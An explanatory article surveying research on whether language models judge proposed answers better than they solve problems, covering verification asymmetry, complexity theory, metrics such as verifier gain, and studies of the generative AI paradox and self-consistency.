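# Which tasks language models judge better than they solve

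## What it means for a model to judge better than it solves

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions and judge answers proposed by others. Developers use models as judges to filter other models' answers, pick the best of several drafts, or select training text for later models. These uses work best when the model judges better than it solves, and how much this holds varies greatly from task to task.

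The expectation that judging should be easier than solving comes from problems such as Sudoku, in which a player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box holds the digits 1 to 9. Filling the grid can take trial and error, because a digit that seems to fit may leave no valid digit for another cell several moves later. Checking a filled grid takes 27 short inspections, one for each row, column and box. But checking every digit in the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes the same work as finding the sum, because the checker has to add each column again, including the carries. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) contrasts these two tasks and adds some that are harder to check than to produce. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test.

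Wei is writing mostly about time and effort. Researchers who study language models usually measure how often the model is right, so the question becomes slightly different: whether a model that fills in few Sudoku grids correctly can still recognise a correct one, and whether this advantage in judging disappears for long sums. The same question applies to recalling a fact, finding a bug in a program or comparing two stories, where it is much less obvious what checking involves.

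### Solvers, judges and their mistakes

A model is a solver when it produces an answer, and a judge when it decides whether a given answer is right or which of two answers is better. Many papers call the solver a "generator" and the judge a "verifier" or "discriminator". One model can fill both roles, and researchers call it self-verification when a model judges its own answers. The gap is how much better a model judges than it solves, on whatever measure is in use.

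A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can make two kinds of mistake. Its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero. If the solver can try again, rejecting a right answer wastes an attempt, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search with a wrong answer.

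Both rates depend on the answers the judge sees as well as on the judge itself. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that a judge will reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more readily than "London". A test full of obviously wrong answers will therefore make almost any judge look good. The rates also depend on how much of the answer the judge reads. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, distinguish a judge that sees only the question and the final answer from one that also sees the justification, which may expose an error or make a wrong answer more persuasive.

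*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps", which a model writes before its final answer. A judge can write one before its verdict. It may check a proposed grid row by row, or it may solve the puzzle from scratch and compare its solution with the proposed one. In the second case judging includes solving, so it is hard to say in what sense judging was easier.

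### Why 80% against 60% proves nothing by itself

Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems in a test and correctly judges 80% of the proposed answers. The 20-point difference means very little as a measure of how much better the model judges than it solves.

One reason is that random guessing gives the correct yes-or-no verdict half the time but essentially never completes a Sudoku grid. The judging score therefore starts from 50% and the solving score from about zero.

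A judge's accuracy also depends on how many of the proposed answers are right. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a solver that is right on 90% of questions, where anyone who accepts every answer is correct 90% of the time without detecting a single error. Likewise, if 80% of the answers in the imagined test are right, a judge that accepts everything scores 80%. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the same verdict, whichever verdict scores higher. A useful judge therefore has to beat 90% when a tenth of the proposed answers are wrong, but only 50% when half are.

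Another correction gives right and wrong answers equal weight, however many there are of each. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking programs that models write, adds the percentage of right answers accepted to the percentage of wrong answers rejected and subtracts 100. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 100. This score equals the percentage of right answers accepted minus the percentage of wrong answers accepted (the false positive rate).

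Even when a judge sees exactly the solver's own answers, its accuracy doesn't determine what share of the answers it accepts are right, which matters to anyone who wants to use them. If 60 of every hundred answers are right and 40 are wrong, a judge with 80% accuracy could accept all 60 right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so that 75% of what it accepts is right. Another judge with the same accuracy could accept 40 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, so that everything it accepts is right.

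Judging accuracy can also exceed solving accuracy when a model has no special skill at checking and the task offers no shortcut for it, because the model can judge an answer by solving the problem again. Suppose a model is right on 60% of its attempts at every problem and its wrong answers never coincide. To judge one of its own answers, it makes a fresh attempt and accepts the answer only if the two agree. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 of the 60 right ones and rejects all 40 wrong ones, so 76 of its verdicts are correct. This method works less well if the second attempt tends to repeat the first one's mistake.

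### Two measures of what a judge adds

A more useful measure is how much the answers improve after a judge filters them. Two versions of this measure recur in the research.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation–verification gap for a solver *f* and a judge *g* as

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

Here *J(f)* is the solver's average score over all questions, which is its accuracy if every answer counts as right or wrong. The judge's score for an answer is *û* with the subscript *g*, and *w* turns that score into a weight. The term *f[w(û)]* is the solver's distribution of answers after each answer's probability is multiplied by its weight and the results for each question are rescaled to add up to one. With yes-or-no verdicts the weights can be 1 and 0, so reweighting discards the rejected answers. The gap is the resulting rise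 in accuracy, which can be negative if the judge tends to discard correct answers.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, whose comparison of 37 models comes later, use a measure called verifier gain:

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}.$$

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If *p* is the solver's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *f* now the false positive rate, then

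$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

The underlying procedure is rejection sampling, in which the solver keeps producing answers until the judge accepts one. Lu and colleagues treat the gain as the limit this procedure approaches when the number of attempts is unrestricted.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Its precision is 54/66, or about 82%, which is a gain of 22 points over the solver's accuracy. (The judge's accuracy is also 82%, since it accepts 54 right answers and rejects 28 wrong ones, but that is a coincidence of these numbers.) If the judge accepted 90% of the wrong answers too, it would pass 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones. Its precision would then be 60%, and the gain would be zero, because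 it would accept right and wrong answers at the same rate.

A little algebra shows what drives the result:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(t-f)}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

A judge helps if it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, so the sign of the gain depends only on *t − f*, the difference from which *VerifierBench* builds its score. The size of the gain also depends on the solver. The table keeps the judge from the example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and changes only the solver.

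| Solver accuracy | Right answers accepted, per 100 attempts | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 attempts | Share of accepted answers that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 25% | 15 points |
| 30% | 27 | 21 | 56% | 26 points |
| 60% | 54 | 12 | 82% | 22 points |
| 90% | 81 | 3 | 96% | 6 points |

A small gain on a task may mean that the judge is poor or that the solver left little to improve. As Song and colleagues point out, no judge can add more than one point to a solver that is already right 99% of the time. They therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the improvement that was still possible there. If the 60% solver in the table were equally accurate on every question, its 22 points out of a possible 40 would be a relative gap of about 55%, and the 90% solver would come out higher, at 64%. But the judge's error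 rates would probably differ between the two solvers. The few mistakes that a very good solver makes are likely to be subtle, and a judge that catches 70% of ordinary errors may miss most of the subtle ones.

The two measures can also give different results for the same verdicts, because Song and colleagues reweight the answers to each question separately, while Lu and colleagues pool all accepted answers. Suppose a solver attempts two questions 50 times each and gets the easy one right every time and the hard one right ten times, for an overall accuracy of 60%. The judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, but it accepts 90% of all answers to the easy question and 30% of all answers to the hard one. It therefore accepts 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, which gives a pooled precision of 80% and a verifier gain of 20 points. But the accepted answers are still 100% right on the easy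 question and 20% right on the hard one, so the generation–verification gap is zero. Resampling until the judge accepts an answer would not make the solver more accurate on either question.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had already raised this problem in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They wanted to know whether a model can tell apart two answers to the same question, and a raw judging score mixes that ability with the ability to notice that a question is difficult. They therefore drew two answers to the same question, kept the one the judge preferred, and compared it with an average answer. If the solver gets a question right 60% of the time, a perfect judge would raise this to 84%, because both answers are wrong only 16% of the time. Choosing at random would leave it at 60%. This method also avoids the need to adjust for the mix of right and wrong answers.

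All of these calculations assume that someone can tell which answers are right. Davidson and colleagues distinguish gaps in factual knowledge and in computation, where a researcher can check each answer against an established truth, from what they call aesthetic gaps, such as recognising fine prose without being able to write it. Figures for aesthetic gaps depend on human preferences, or on another model's, so calling an answer "right" is a weaker claim.

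### Three views of where the gap comes from

Researchers disagree about which tasks should show a gap. One view is that judging is easier than solving when solving requires a search through many candidates and checking does not, as in Wei's Sudoku example. Another is that a model's judging depends on what it has learned, so a task's theoretical difficulty matters little. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* for models that work by something like approximate retrieval. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) also hypothesizes that models can learn to produce expert-like work without a matching ability to understand it. A third view is that the gap depends on what the check itself requires. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that transformers, the networks behind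 most language models, can learn to check long plans if counting actions is enough. They also give reasons to expect failure if the check depends on finding the last action that changed something.

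## The view that checking is easier wherever solving needs search

The search view comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Graph colouring is a standard example. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and the task is to give each point one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A graph with 100 points has 3<sup>100</sup> possible colourings, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. Clever methods skip most of them, but for every known method that works on all graphs, the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the hardest graphs. Checking a proposed colouring takes one comparison per line, or 250 comparisons for a graph with 250 lines.

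Graph colouring belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a program can check quickly. In graph colouring, the question is whether a valid colouring exists, and the colouring is the certificate. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the questions a program can answer quickly without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself.

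Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes were equal, a quick method for colouring graphs would exist. Davidson and colleagues trace what they call computational gaps to the distinction between P and NP, and write that solving is "provably harder" than checking for many problems. For problems in NP, that proof needs the assumption that P differs from NP. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product. Checking the answer takes a split second and finding it is practically impossible, but again nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist.

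### From programs to language models

A judge can check a finished Sudoku grid without the guessing and backtracking that solving it may require. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) describes such a check as a "collision test", in which comparing a wrong candidate with the problem reveals the constraints it violates, including some that the model might have overlooked while solving. The paper assumes that models find checking easier because most people believe P differs from NP, and models are aligned with most people. This argument is much weaker, because a model's abilities don't follow from the opinions in its training text, and the P versus NP conjecture is about the best possible program, which a language model is not. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also compares some of the tasks that models face with NP, but warns that the similarity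 is structural, not a formal equivalence.

That paper also gives a formula that shows why developers would like the search view to be true. If a solver has a small chance *p* of success on each attempt and a perfect checker inspects the results, the chance of finding a right answer within *k* attempts is about 1 − e<sup>−pk</sup>. A solver that succeeds once in 50 attempts would have an 86% chance of success within 100. *Variation in Verification* (2025) cites the asymmetry as a reason to study judging as a separate ability, since a cheaper judge might replace a leading one.

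Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument for transformers in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. They represent a deduction as a path through a graph whose points are intermediate conclusions and whose arrows are valid inferences. Solving means finding a path from the premises to the conclusion. Checking a proposed path means looking up each of its arrows, and the lookups don't depend on each other, so a circuit with a fixed number of layers can do them all at once and then test whether every one succeeded. Checking is therefore in TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve if their gates can take majority votes. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, and one of suitable size can solve any problem in this class in a single pass.

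Finding a route is harder to do all at once, because the points within five steps of the premises depend on the points within four. If each inference needs only one earlier conclusion, the task is as hard as any in a class called NL. If an inference can need several earlier conclusions together, the task is at least as hard as any in P. Most researchers believe that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than either class, though this too is unproved. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can find routes through graphs of every size in a single pass. Circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the graph's size can solve the simpler version, by working out what is reachable within two steps, then four, then eight, and so on. Feng and colleagues mistakenly claim, subject to another conjecture, that such circuits cannot solve it.

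This argument extends the search view to problems in P. A conventional program can easily find a route through a graph, so the task is much easier than colouring, but checking a route could still be easier for a transformer than finding one. The argument applies only to a model that answers immediately, because a chain of thought gives the model many passes in which to explore the graph one step at a time. The judge must also see the whole route and be able to distinguish valid inferences from invalid ones. If it sees only the final conclusion, it has to find a route itself, and if it has learned a false inference, it may accept a broken chain.

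### Wei's conditions and the value of preparation

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei applies the idea to tasks with no formal definition. Engineers need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. BrowseComp, a test for models that browse the web, asks questions that can take hundreds of pages to answer, but a proposed answer needs only a few searches to see whether it fits. Alongside long sums, Wei's examples of near-symmetry include some data-processing programs, since following another person's code can take as long as writing one's own. (The Instagram example depends on what "works" means. A layperson can see that the pages load, but not whether the site leaks passwords.)

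Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI is easier to train on a task the more verifiable the task is. Five conditions make a task verifiable in this sense:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them.

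Wei's example of a task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. Google has worked on this problem with AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes candidates and keeps the ones that score best.

None of these conditions involves search. Adding two 900-digit numbers meets the first four, because a computer can check the answer almost instantly. Yet checking the answer takes as much work as finding it. So the law predicts which tasks AI will learn to solve, but not which tasks a model judges better than it solves.

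The same distinction matters for Wei's point that people can create an asymmetry by preparing in advance. With an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition problem is trivial. With enough test cases, people can check whether a program is correct without reading it. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a name missing from the list still needs investigation. *RLVE* (2025), which describes a collection of automatically checked training puzzles, gives an example of preparation for Sudoku. The puzzle generator starts with a complete grid and blanks out some cells, so the designers need a program to check the rules but don't need one to solve the puzzle.

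In all these cases, checking is easier for whoever has the answer key or runs the program. *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests included, from problems that can be checked only with privileged information, such as an answer key. A language model that judges a competition answer without the key faces the same difficulty as the solver, unless the problem offers another way to test the answer.

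### The halting argument

John Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that the intuition behind the search view is close to circular. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so thinking about NP only teaches people that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. As a counterexample, Wentworth uses programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing such a program is trivial, but no program can correctly decide whether every program it might receive halts.

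One commenter replied that the comparison is uneven because the solver has to produce only one program of its choosing, while the judge needs a method that covers every possible program. Many individual programs are easy to judge, and another commenter pointed out that a program without loops or recursive calls obviously halts. A third reply was that the judge can require a proof with the program and reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

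The commenter who made the first reply also offered what they considered a better counterexample, the task of producing a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Multiplying two large primes gives such a number immediately, but there is no known quick way to confirm this property from the product alone. This reverses the factoring example. If the solver also submits the two primes, checking is easy again, so the difficulty of checking depends on what the solver has to submit.

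These examples depend on the solver being free to choose what it produces. When a question has a single right answer, a judge can solve it again and compare, so judging takes at most slightly more work than solving. That limit doesn't apply when the task is to produce anything with a certain property. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) makes the related point that, for formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), generating text under constraints is harder than sampling freely. A model asked for an essay can choose its own claims, and a fact-checker then has to check whichever ones it chose. This explains why Wei's examples of hard checking, essays and diets, are so different from Sudoku.

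An impossibility result about all programs is weak evidence of how often a judge will be wrong in practice, because most answers from language models are neither trivial programs nor deliberately obscure ones. The result matters more if someone is trying to fool the judge. One participant in the same discussion argued that the need to cover all inputs then becomes a real problem, because the solver may look for the cases that the judge gets wrong. The participant added that people tend to delegate work that is easy to check, which makes checking look easier than it is.

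In software security, it is usually easy to confirm a particular flaw once someone has pointed it out, and a demonstrated attack proves that it exists. Confirming that a program has no flaws is harder because it means ruling out every possible attack. Graph colouring has the same asymmetry. A valid colouring proves that a graph can be coloured with a given number of colours, but nobody knows how to give a short, easily checked proof for every graph that cannot be. If a solver answers "impossible" without a proof, the judge may have to do the whole search.

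### "Hard to verify" covers several difficulties

Testing the diet in Wei's example takes years, but the outcome might eventually be clear. Showing that software is secure is difficult because the claim covers every possible attack. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) distinguishes checks that take a lot of time or money from subjective ones, and contrasts both with easy checks, such as clicking a link to see whether the page exists. More money or patience can help with the first kind, but does little to settle a disagreement about what counts as good.

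Whether a task looks checkable also depends on how good the solver is. For example, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tests 12 models released over three years on one task, reproducing a piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable at the time. Of these difficulties, the search view addresses only how much work it takes to check an answer compared with finding one.

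### Small puzzles and unreliable checkers

Complexity classes describe how work grows as problems get larger, so they are almost no help in judging how hard a 4-by-4 Sudoku is. Only 288 complete grids of that size exist, and a player can often fill one in by elimination, without guessing. Checking the 12 rows, columns and boxes may not be much less work than solving the puzzle. *RLVE* describes solving Sudoku as intractable, but this applies only to a family of puzzles whose grids grow without limit. An ordinary laptop solves a 9-by-9 puzzle in a fraction of a second.

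Complexity theory also counts steps and assumes that each one is carried out correctly, but a language model can misread a row. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a repeated digit in 2% of correct rows, columns and boxes, and that these errors are independent. It would then reject 42% of correct 9-by-9 Sudoku grids, because each grid has 27 rows, columns and boxes to check.

### What the view predicts

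The search view still leads to definite predictions if we set aside formal complexity classes and compare the work of finding an answer with the work of checking it.

| Task | Work of solving | Work of checking | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Sudoku grids and graph colouring | Trying many candidates | One pass over the rules | Large |
| Plans | Choosing among many sequences of actions | Following one sequence to its end | Large |
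| Single facts | Recalling the answer | Recalling it and comparing | None from search |
| Questions that set several conditions | Looking through many candidates | Testing one candidate against each condition | Large |
| Long sums | Adding every column | Adding every column again | None |
| Equations and factoring | A derivation or a search | Substituting or multiplying back | Large |
| Mathematical answers with no such test | A derivation | The same derivation | Little or none |
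| Proofs written out in full | Finding a chain of steps | Checking each step | Large |
| Programs, judged by reading | Writing one that works | Confirming that it works on every input | Small or negative, but large for confirming a reported bug |
| Summaries | Writing statements that the source supports | Comparing each statement with the source | Little or none |
| Stories | Writing something good | No agreed test | No clear prediction |

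The view also predicts that the gap between checking and solving widens as a puzzle grows, because the search grows faster than the check. Verifier gain may not show this once the solver almost never succeeds, because even a verifier with a low false positive rate then accepts more wrong answers than right ones. The fairest comparison therefore uses puzzle sizes at which the solver still sometimes succeeds. Tasks should also rank by this gap in roughly the same order for every model, because the amount of search depends on the task, not on the model's training. If one model judges plans much better than it makes them and another of similar ability doesn't, search alone cannot explain the difference.

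## The view that judging depends on what the model has learned

Stechly and colleagues, in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, think the search view is wrong to predict the gap from the task alone, without considering how a language model reaches its verdict. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* traces the belief that checking is easier to complexity theory, and argues that complexity should be irrelevant to a model to the extent that it works by approximate retrieval.

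In approximate retrieval, a model adapts similar text from its training instead of working through the problem. This takes about the same effort for a large graph as for a small one, and it succeeds if the training text contained something close enough. The number of steps that solving and checking require therefore doesn't predict which one the model does better.

This removes one reason to expect a gap but doesn't rule one out. Comparing two colours is common in text, while the colouring of one particular graph probably appears nowhere. A model that only retrieves could therefore still check colourings better than it finds them. The gap would exist because the check is familiar, and it would disappear if the check became unfamiliar.

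### Learning to write without learning to judge

*The Generative AI Paradox* offers a reason why training might favour solving. A model learns to reproduce text that experts wrote, and it learns to understand that text only where understanding helps with reproducing it. The paper compares models with people:

$$g(\text{human},t) = g(\text{model},t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human},t) - u(\text{model},t) > \varepsilon$$

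Here *g* is the score for producing answers to a task *t*, *u* is the score for understanding such answers, and *ε* is a margin large enough to matter. That is, a person who produces answers as well as the model does should understand such answers clearly better than the model does.

The paper measures understanding in two ways. Selective tests require choosing the right answer from a set of candidates, and interrogative tests require answering questions about a text or image that a model has produced. The language experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. Crowd workers took the selective tests and rated both the models' answers and reference answers written by people. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at producing answers but lost to them at selecting answers, and on seven of those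 10, both models did.

GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the alternatives summarised unrelated articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. The researchers made these harder alternatives by changing names and other details in the article and having GPT-4 summarise the altered version. GPT-4 may therefore have preferred its own style to that of the human reference summary, in which case the 19% reflects that preference as well as missed errors.

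In the interrogative tests, a model might write an article to fit a given summary and then have to pick that summary from several options. Both models often made mistakes about their own text, and people who read the same text did better.

Besides the training objective, the paper proposes three causes. Models imitate writing by many authors, so they may favour text with the right overall style over text with the right details. They have also seen so many solutions that they can often reuse one where a person would have to reason. Finally, people find producing expert work harder than judging it, so developers have more to gain from models that produce it. The experiments don't separate these causes, and they cover models from 2023.

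### What a comparison with people leaves open

A model can judge less accurately than people do and still judge more accurately than it solves. Suppose a person and a model each write acceptable answers 70% of the time, but the person picks the right answer from a set 98% of the time and the model 85%. The paradox holds because the model matches the person at writing and trails by 13 points at selecting, even though it selects more accurately than it writes.

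The paper's image experiments fit this pattern. Midjourney, an image generator, produced a matching image for 63% of the prompts in DrawBench, a set of difficult descriptions. The best of eight image-matching models chose the right image from a pair 85% of the time, and people did so every time. On the easier COCO captions, Midjourney scored 85%, the best image-matching model 88% and people 93%. These figures don't establish a positive gap either, because guessing picks the right image from a pair half the time, and the generator and the judges were different models.

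In another test, GPT-4 wrote sentences under precise constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" third, "beach" seventh and "math" tenth, and also judged whether its sentences met those constraints. It was often better at judging than at writing. The paper suggests that precise constraints are easy to check but hard to meet, as the search view also predicts.

### The same questions in both roles

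A direct test has to compare how well a model judges answers with how well it answers questions itself. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, made this comparison using 905 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each model answered the questions and then judged other models' answers without seeing an answer key. The last row of the table shows roughly what a judge would score by always giving the verdict that is more often correct.

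| Judge | Accuracy when solving | Judging GPT-3.5 | Judging GPT-4 | Judging PaLM-2 | Judging Vicuna-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | – | 78% | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 88% | – | 87% | 64% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 79% | 79% | – | 52% |
| Same verdict every time | – | 79% | 88% | 66% | 54% |

On average, GPT-4 judged less accurately than it solved (80% against 88%), while PaLM-2 judged more accurately than it solved (70% against 66%). But GPT-4 did better than always giving the same verdict on every set of answers it judged, and PaLM-2 never did (last row). Most of GPT-4's drop came from judging the answers of Vicuna-13b, a weaker model that often added new questions to its answers.

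The models accepted wrong answers even to questions they had answered correctly themselves. PaLM-2 accepted 262 of 313 such answers (84%), GPT-3.5 accepted 68% and GPT-4 accepted 20%, though GPT-4 also rejected 21% of the right answers. A judge that solved each question again and compared the answers would have made few of these mistakes, so the models evidently didn't judge that way. A model can therefore answer a question correctly and still fail to use that answer when judging.

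Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, measured solving and judging on the same scale. A model generated several answers to a question and then chose the one it judged best. The researchers compared the accuracy of its choices with that of a random pick from the same answers. They tested 14 models on school mathematics, trivia, truthful answering and following instructions, and found a statistically reliable gain in only two cases, both on trivia. LLaMA-2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1.

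Some gaps were negative. The smallest LLaMA-2 model's score on trivia fell from 37% to 20%. Choosing at random would have kept the score at 37%, so the model either tended to pick wrong answers or failed to name a valid option, which the researchers scored as choosing the worst answer available.

The many results near zero are weaker evidence of poor judging. GPT-4-turbo's mathematics answers were already 93.6% correct, so a perfect judge could have raised accuracy by at most 6.4 points, and by less if all the candidate answers to some questions were wrong. Judging also improved when the researchers replaced the wrong answers with ones that were easier to reject, such as correct answers to unrelated trivia questions.

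Two other models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, showed larger gaps of 4 to 6 points on trivia and truthful answering. They learned by restoring missing stretches of text instead of only predicting the next word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-word training partly explains the weak judging in other models, but caution that the training data differed too. Training to follow instructions usually includes many classification exercises, yet it brought no consistent benefit. On mathematics, LLaMA-2 70B's gap fell from +2.2 points before chat training to −5.9 after it. What a model has learned may well explain these differences, but the experiment can't isolate which part of the training was responsible.

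### Defining a concept and recognising an example

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can apply the concepts they define. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Even after defining a concept correctly, the models misclassified about 28% of examples. They also failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example under given constraints, and equally often when asked to edit one. The paper calls such failures "potemkins", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

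These figures are weak evidence about the gap between judging and solving. The error rate is 28% when judging and 40% when producing, but guessing gets half the classifications right. The paper therefore doubles the classification error to 55%, so that guessing counts as 100%, and on that scale judging looks worse. In one of its examples, though, GPT-4o judged better than it solved. It explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

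The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study tested no people. This weakens the paper's claim that no human would make such errors, but the models' failures to apply their own definitions remain. (The post also halves the error rates for producing and editing, although the paper had doubled only the classification figures.)

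Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify it in a separate query. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in about 32% of cases, and those of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in about 2%. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write bad haikus and approve of them all. DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the constrained production tasks, so it may also have accepted many wrong examples of its own, but the prompts in the two tests differed, so this is only a suspicion.

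A study of newer models gives the suspicion some support. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judge their own output. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is full agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept. In another test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 on the first test and 0.13 on the second, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, though a badly rewritten question would also lower the second score. In a medical setting, the models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of the mistakes physicians had identified. High agreement can therefore mean that a model repeats its errors when it checks its work.

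*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines a similar split in reasoning about other people's minds, where a model may identify what a character believes but fail to apply that knowledge. The shortfall in applying it was large on one benchmark and ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points on another. On a third, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better at applying than at identifying. Extra help in the prompt or further training removed some of the failures, so the models already had at least some of the ability but weren't using it.

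### Rare answers and common checks

Familiarity also affects the two roles differently. Asked for a noble gas, a model will say "helium" far more often than "oganesson", although a good judge accepts both. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, derive how the two roles should relate in an ideal reasoner that never gives an answer it believes is wrong:

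$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} \approx \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}$$

The judge accepts the answer with probability *p<sub>V</sub>*. The solver gives it with probability *p<sub>G</sub>* when asked for a right answer, and with probability *p<sub>G′</sub>* when asked for a wrong one. Dividing *p<sub>G</sub>* by *p<sub>G′</sub>* cancels out the effect of how common the wording is, assuming it affects both requests equally. Suppose a model says "helium" 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.4% of the time when asked for something that isn't one. For "oganesson", the figures are 0.1% and 0.001%. Both ratios are 100 to 1, so the judge should accept either answer with a probability of about 99%.

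The correction proved useful even though language models are not ideal reasoners. Rodriguez and colleagues trained models so that the corrected solving scores ranked answers in the same order as the judging scores. This raised the correlation between the two sets of scores by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method. They mostly studied tasks that models already judged better than they solved, so the result doesn't show how common such tasks are.

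Together with the retrieval argument, this suggests that the gap between judging and solving should be largest when right answers are rare in the training text but examples of checking them are common, and small or negative when the reverse holds. News summaries may be a case of the reverse, since finished summaries are probably much more common online than lists of the errors in a draft.

### Predictions about familiarity

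If this view is right, two tasks whose answers take equal work to check can show different gaps between judging and solving, depending on how often people write out each kind of check. Differences in training would also explain why models of similar ability might show different gaps on the same task.

A sharper test is to rename the terms in a puzzle. Stechly and colleagues use Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and "Mystery Blocksworld", the same puzzle with unfamiliar names. Renaming doesn't change the length of the search or the check, so on the search view the gap between judging and solving should remain. If judging depends on familiar wording more than solving does, the gap should shrink. But renaming may hurt solving more than judging, in which case the gap could grow even though judging got worse, so a fair test has to report both scores.

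Under this view, a model can also be worse at judging than at solving questions with a single right answer, because when judging it may fail to use what it has learned, as in the trivia tests.

Stechly and colleagues criticise defenders of language models who blame every failure on missing training and credit every success to general ability. The familiarity view would be circular, and just as hard to refute, if researchers inferred what is familiar from the scores. They need to measure familiarity separately, by searching the training text where a developer has published it or by changing the names in a problem and leaving the rest alone.

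## The view that the work of the check decides

The third view holds that how well a language model judges depends more on the kind of work the check requires than on the length of the search or the familiarity of the subject. For example, one pass is enough to check either a finished Sudoku grid or a plan of 100 actions. The checker can inspect the grid's rows, columns and boxes in any order and forget each one before looking at the next. With the plan, it has to keep track of the effects of earlier actions, because it can't tell whether action 58 is possible without knowing the situation after action 57.

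Inspecting one row of a grid is a local check, which covers one small part of an answer and needs no record of the rest. Following a plan requires state tracking, which means keeping a record of a situation up to date as actions change it. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) divides this ability into a model of the situation, an understanding of what each action does to it, and a memory of its current state.

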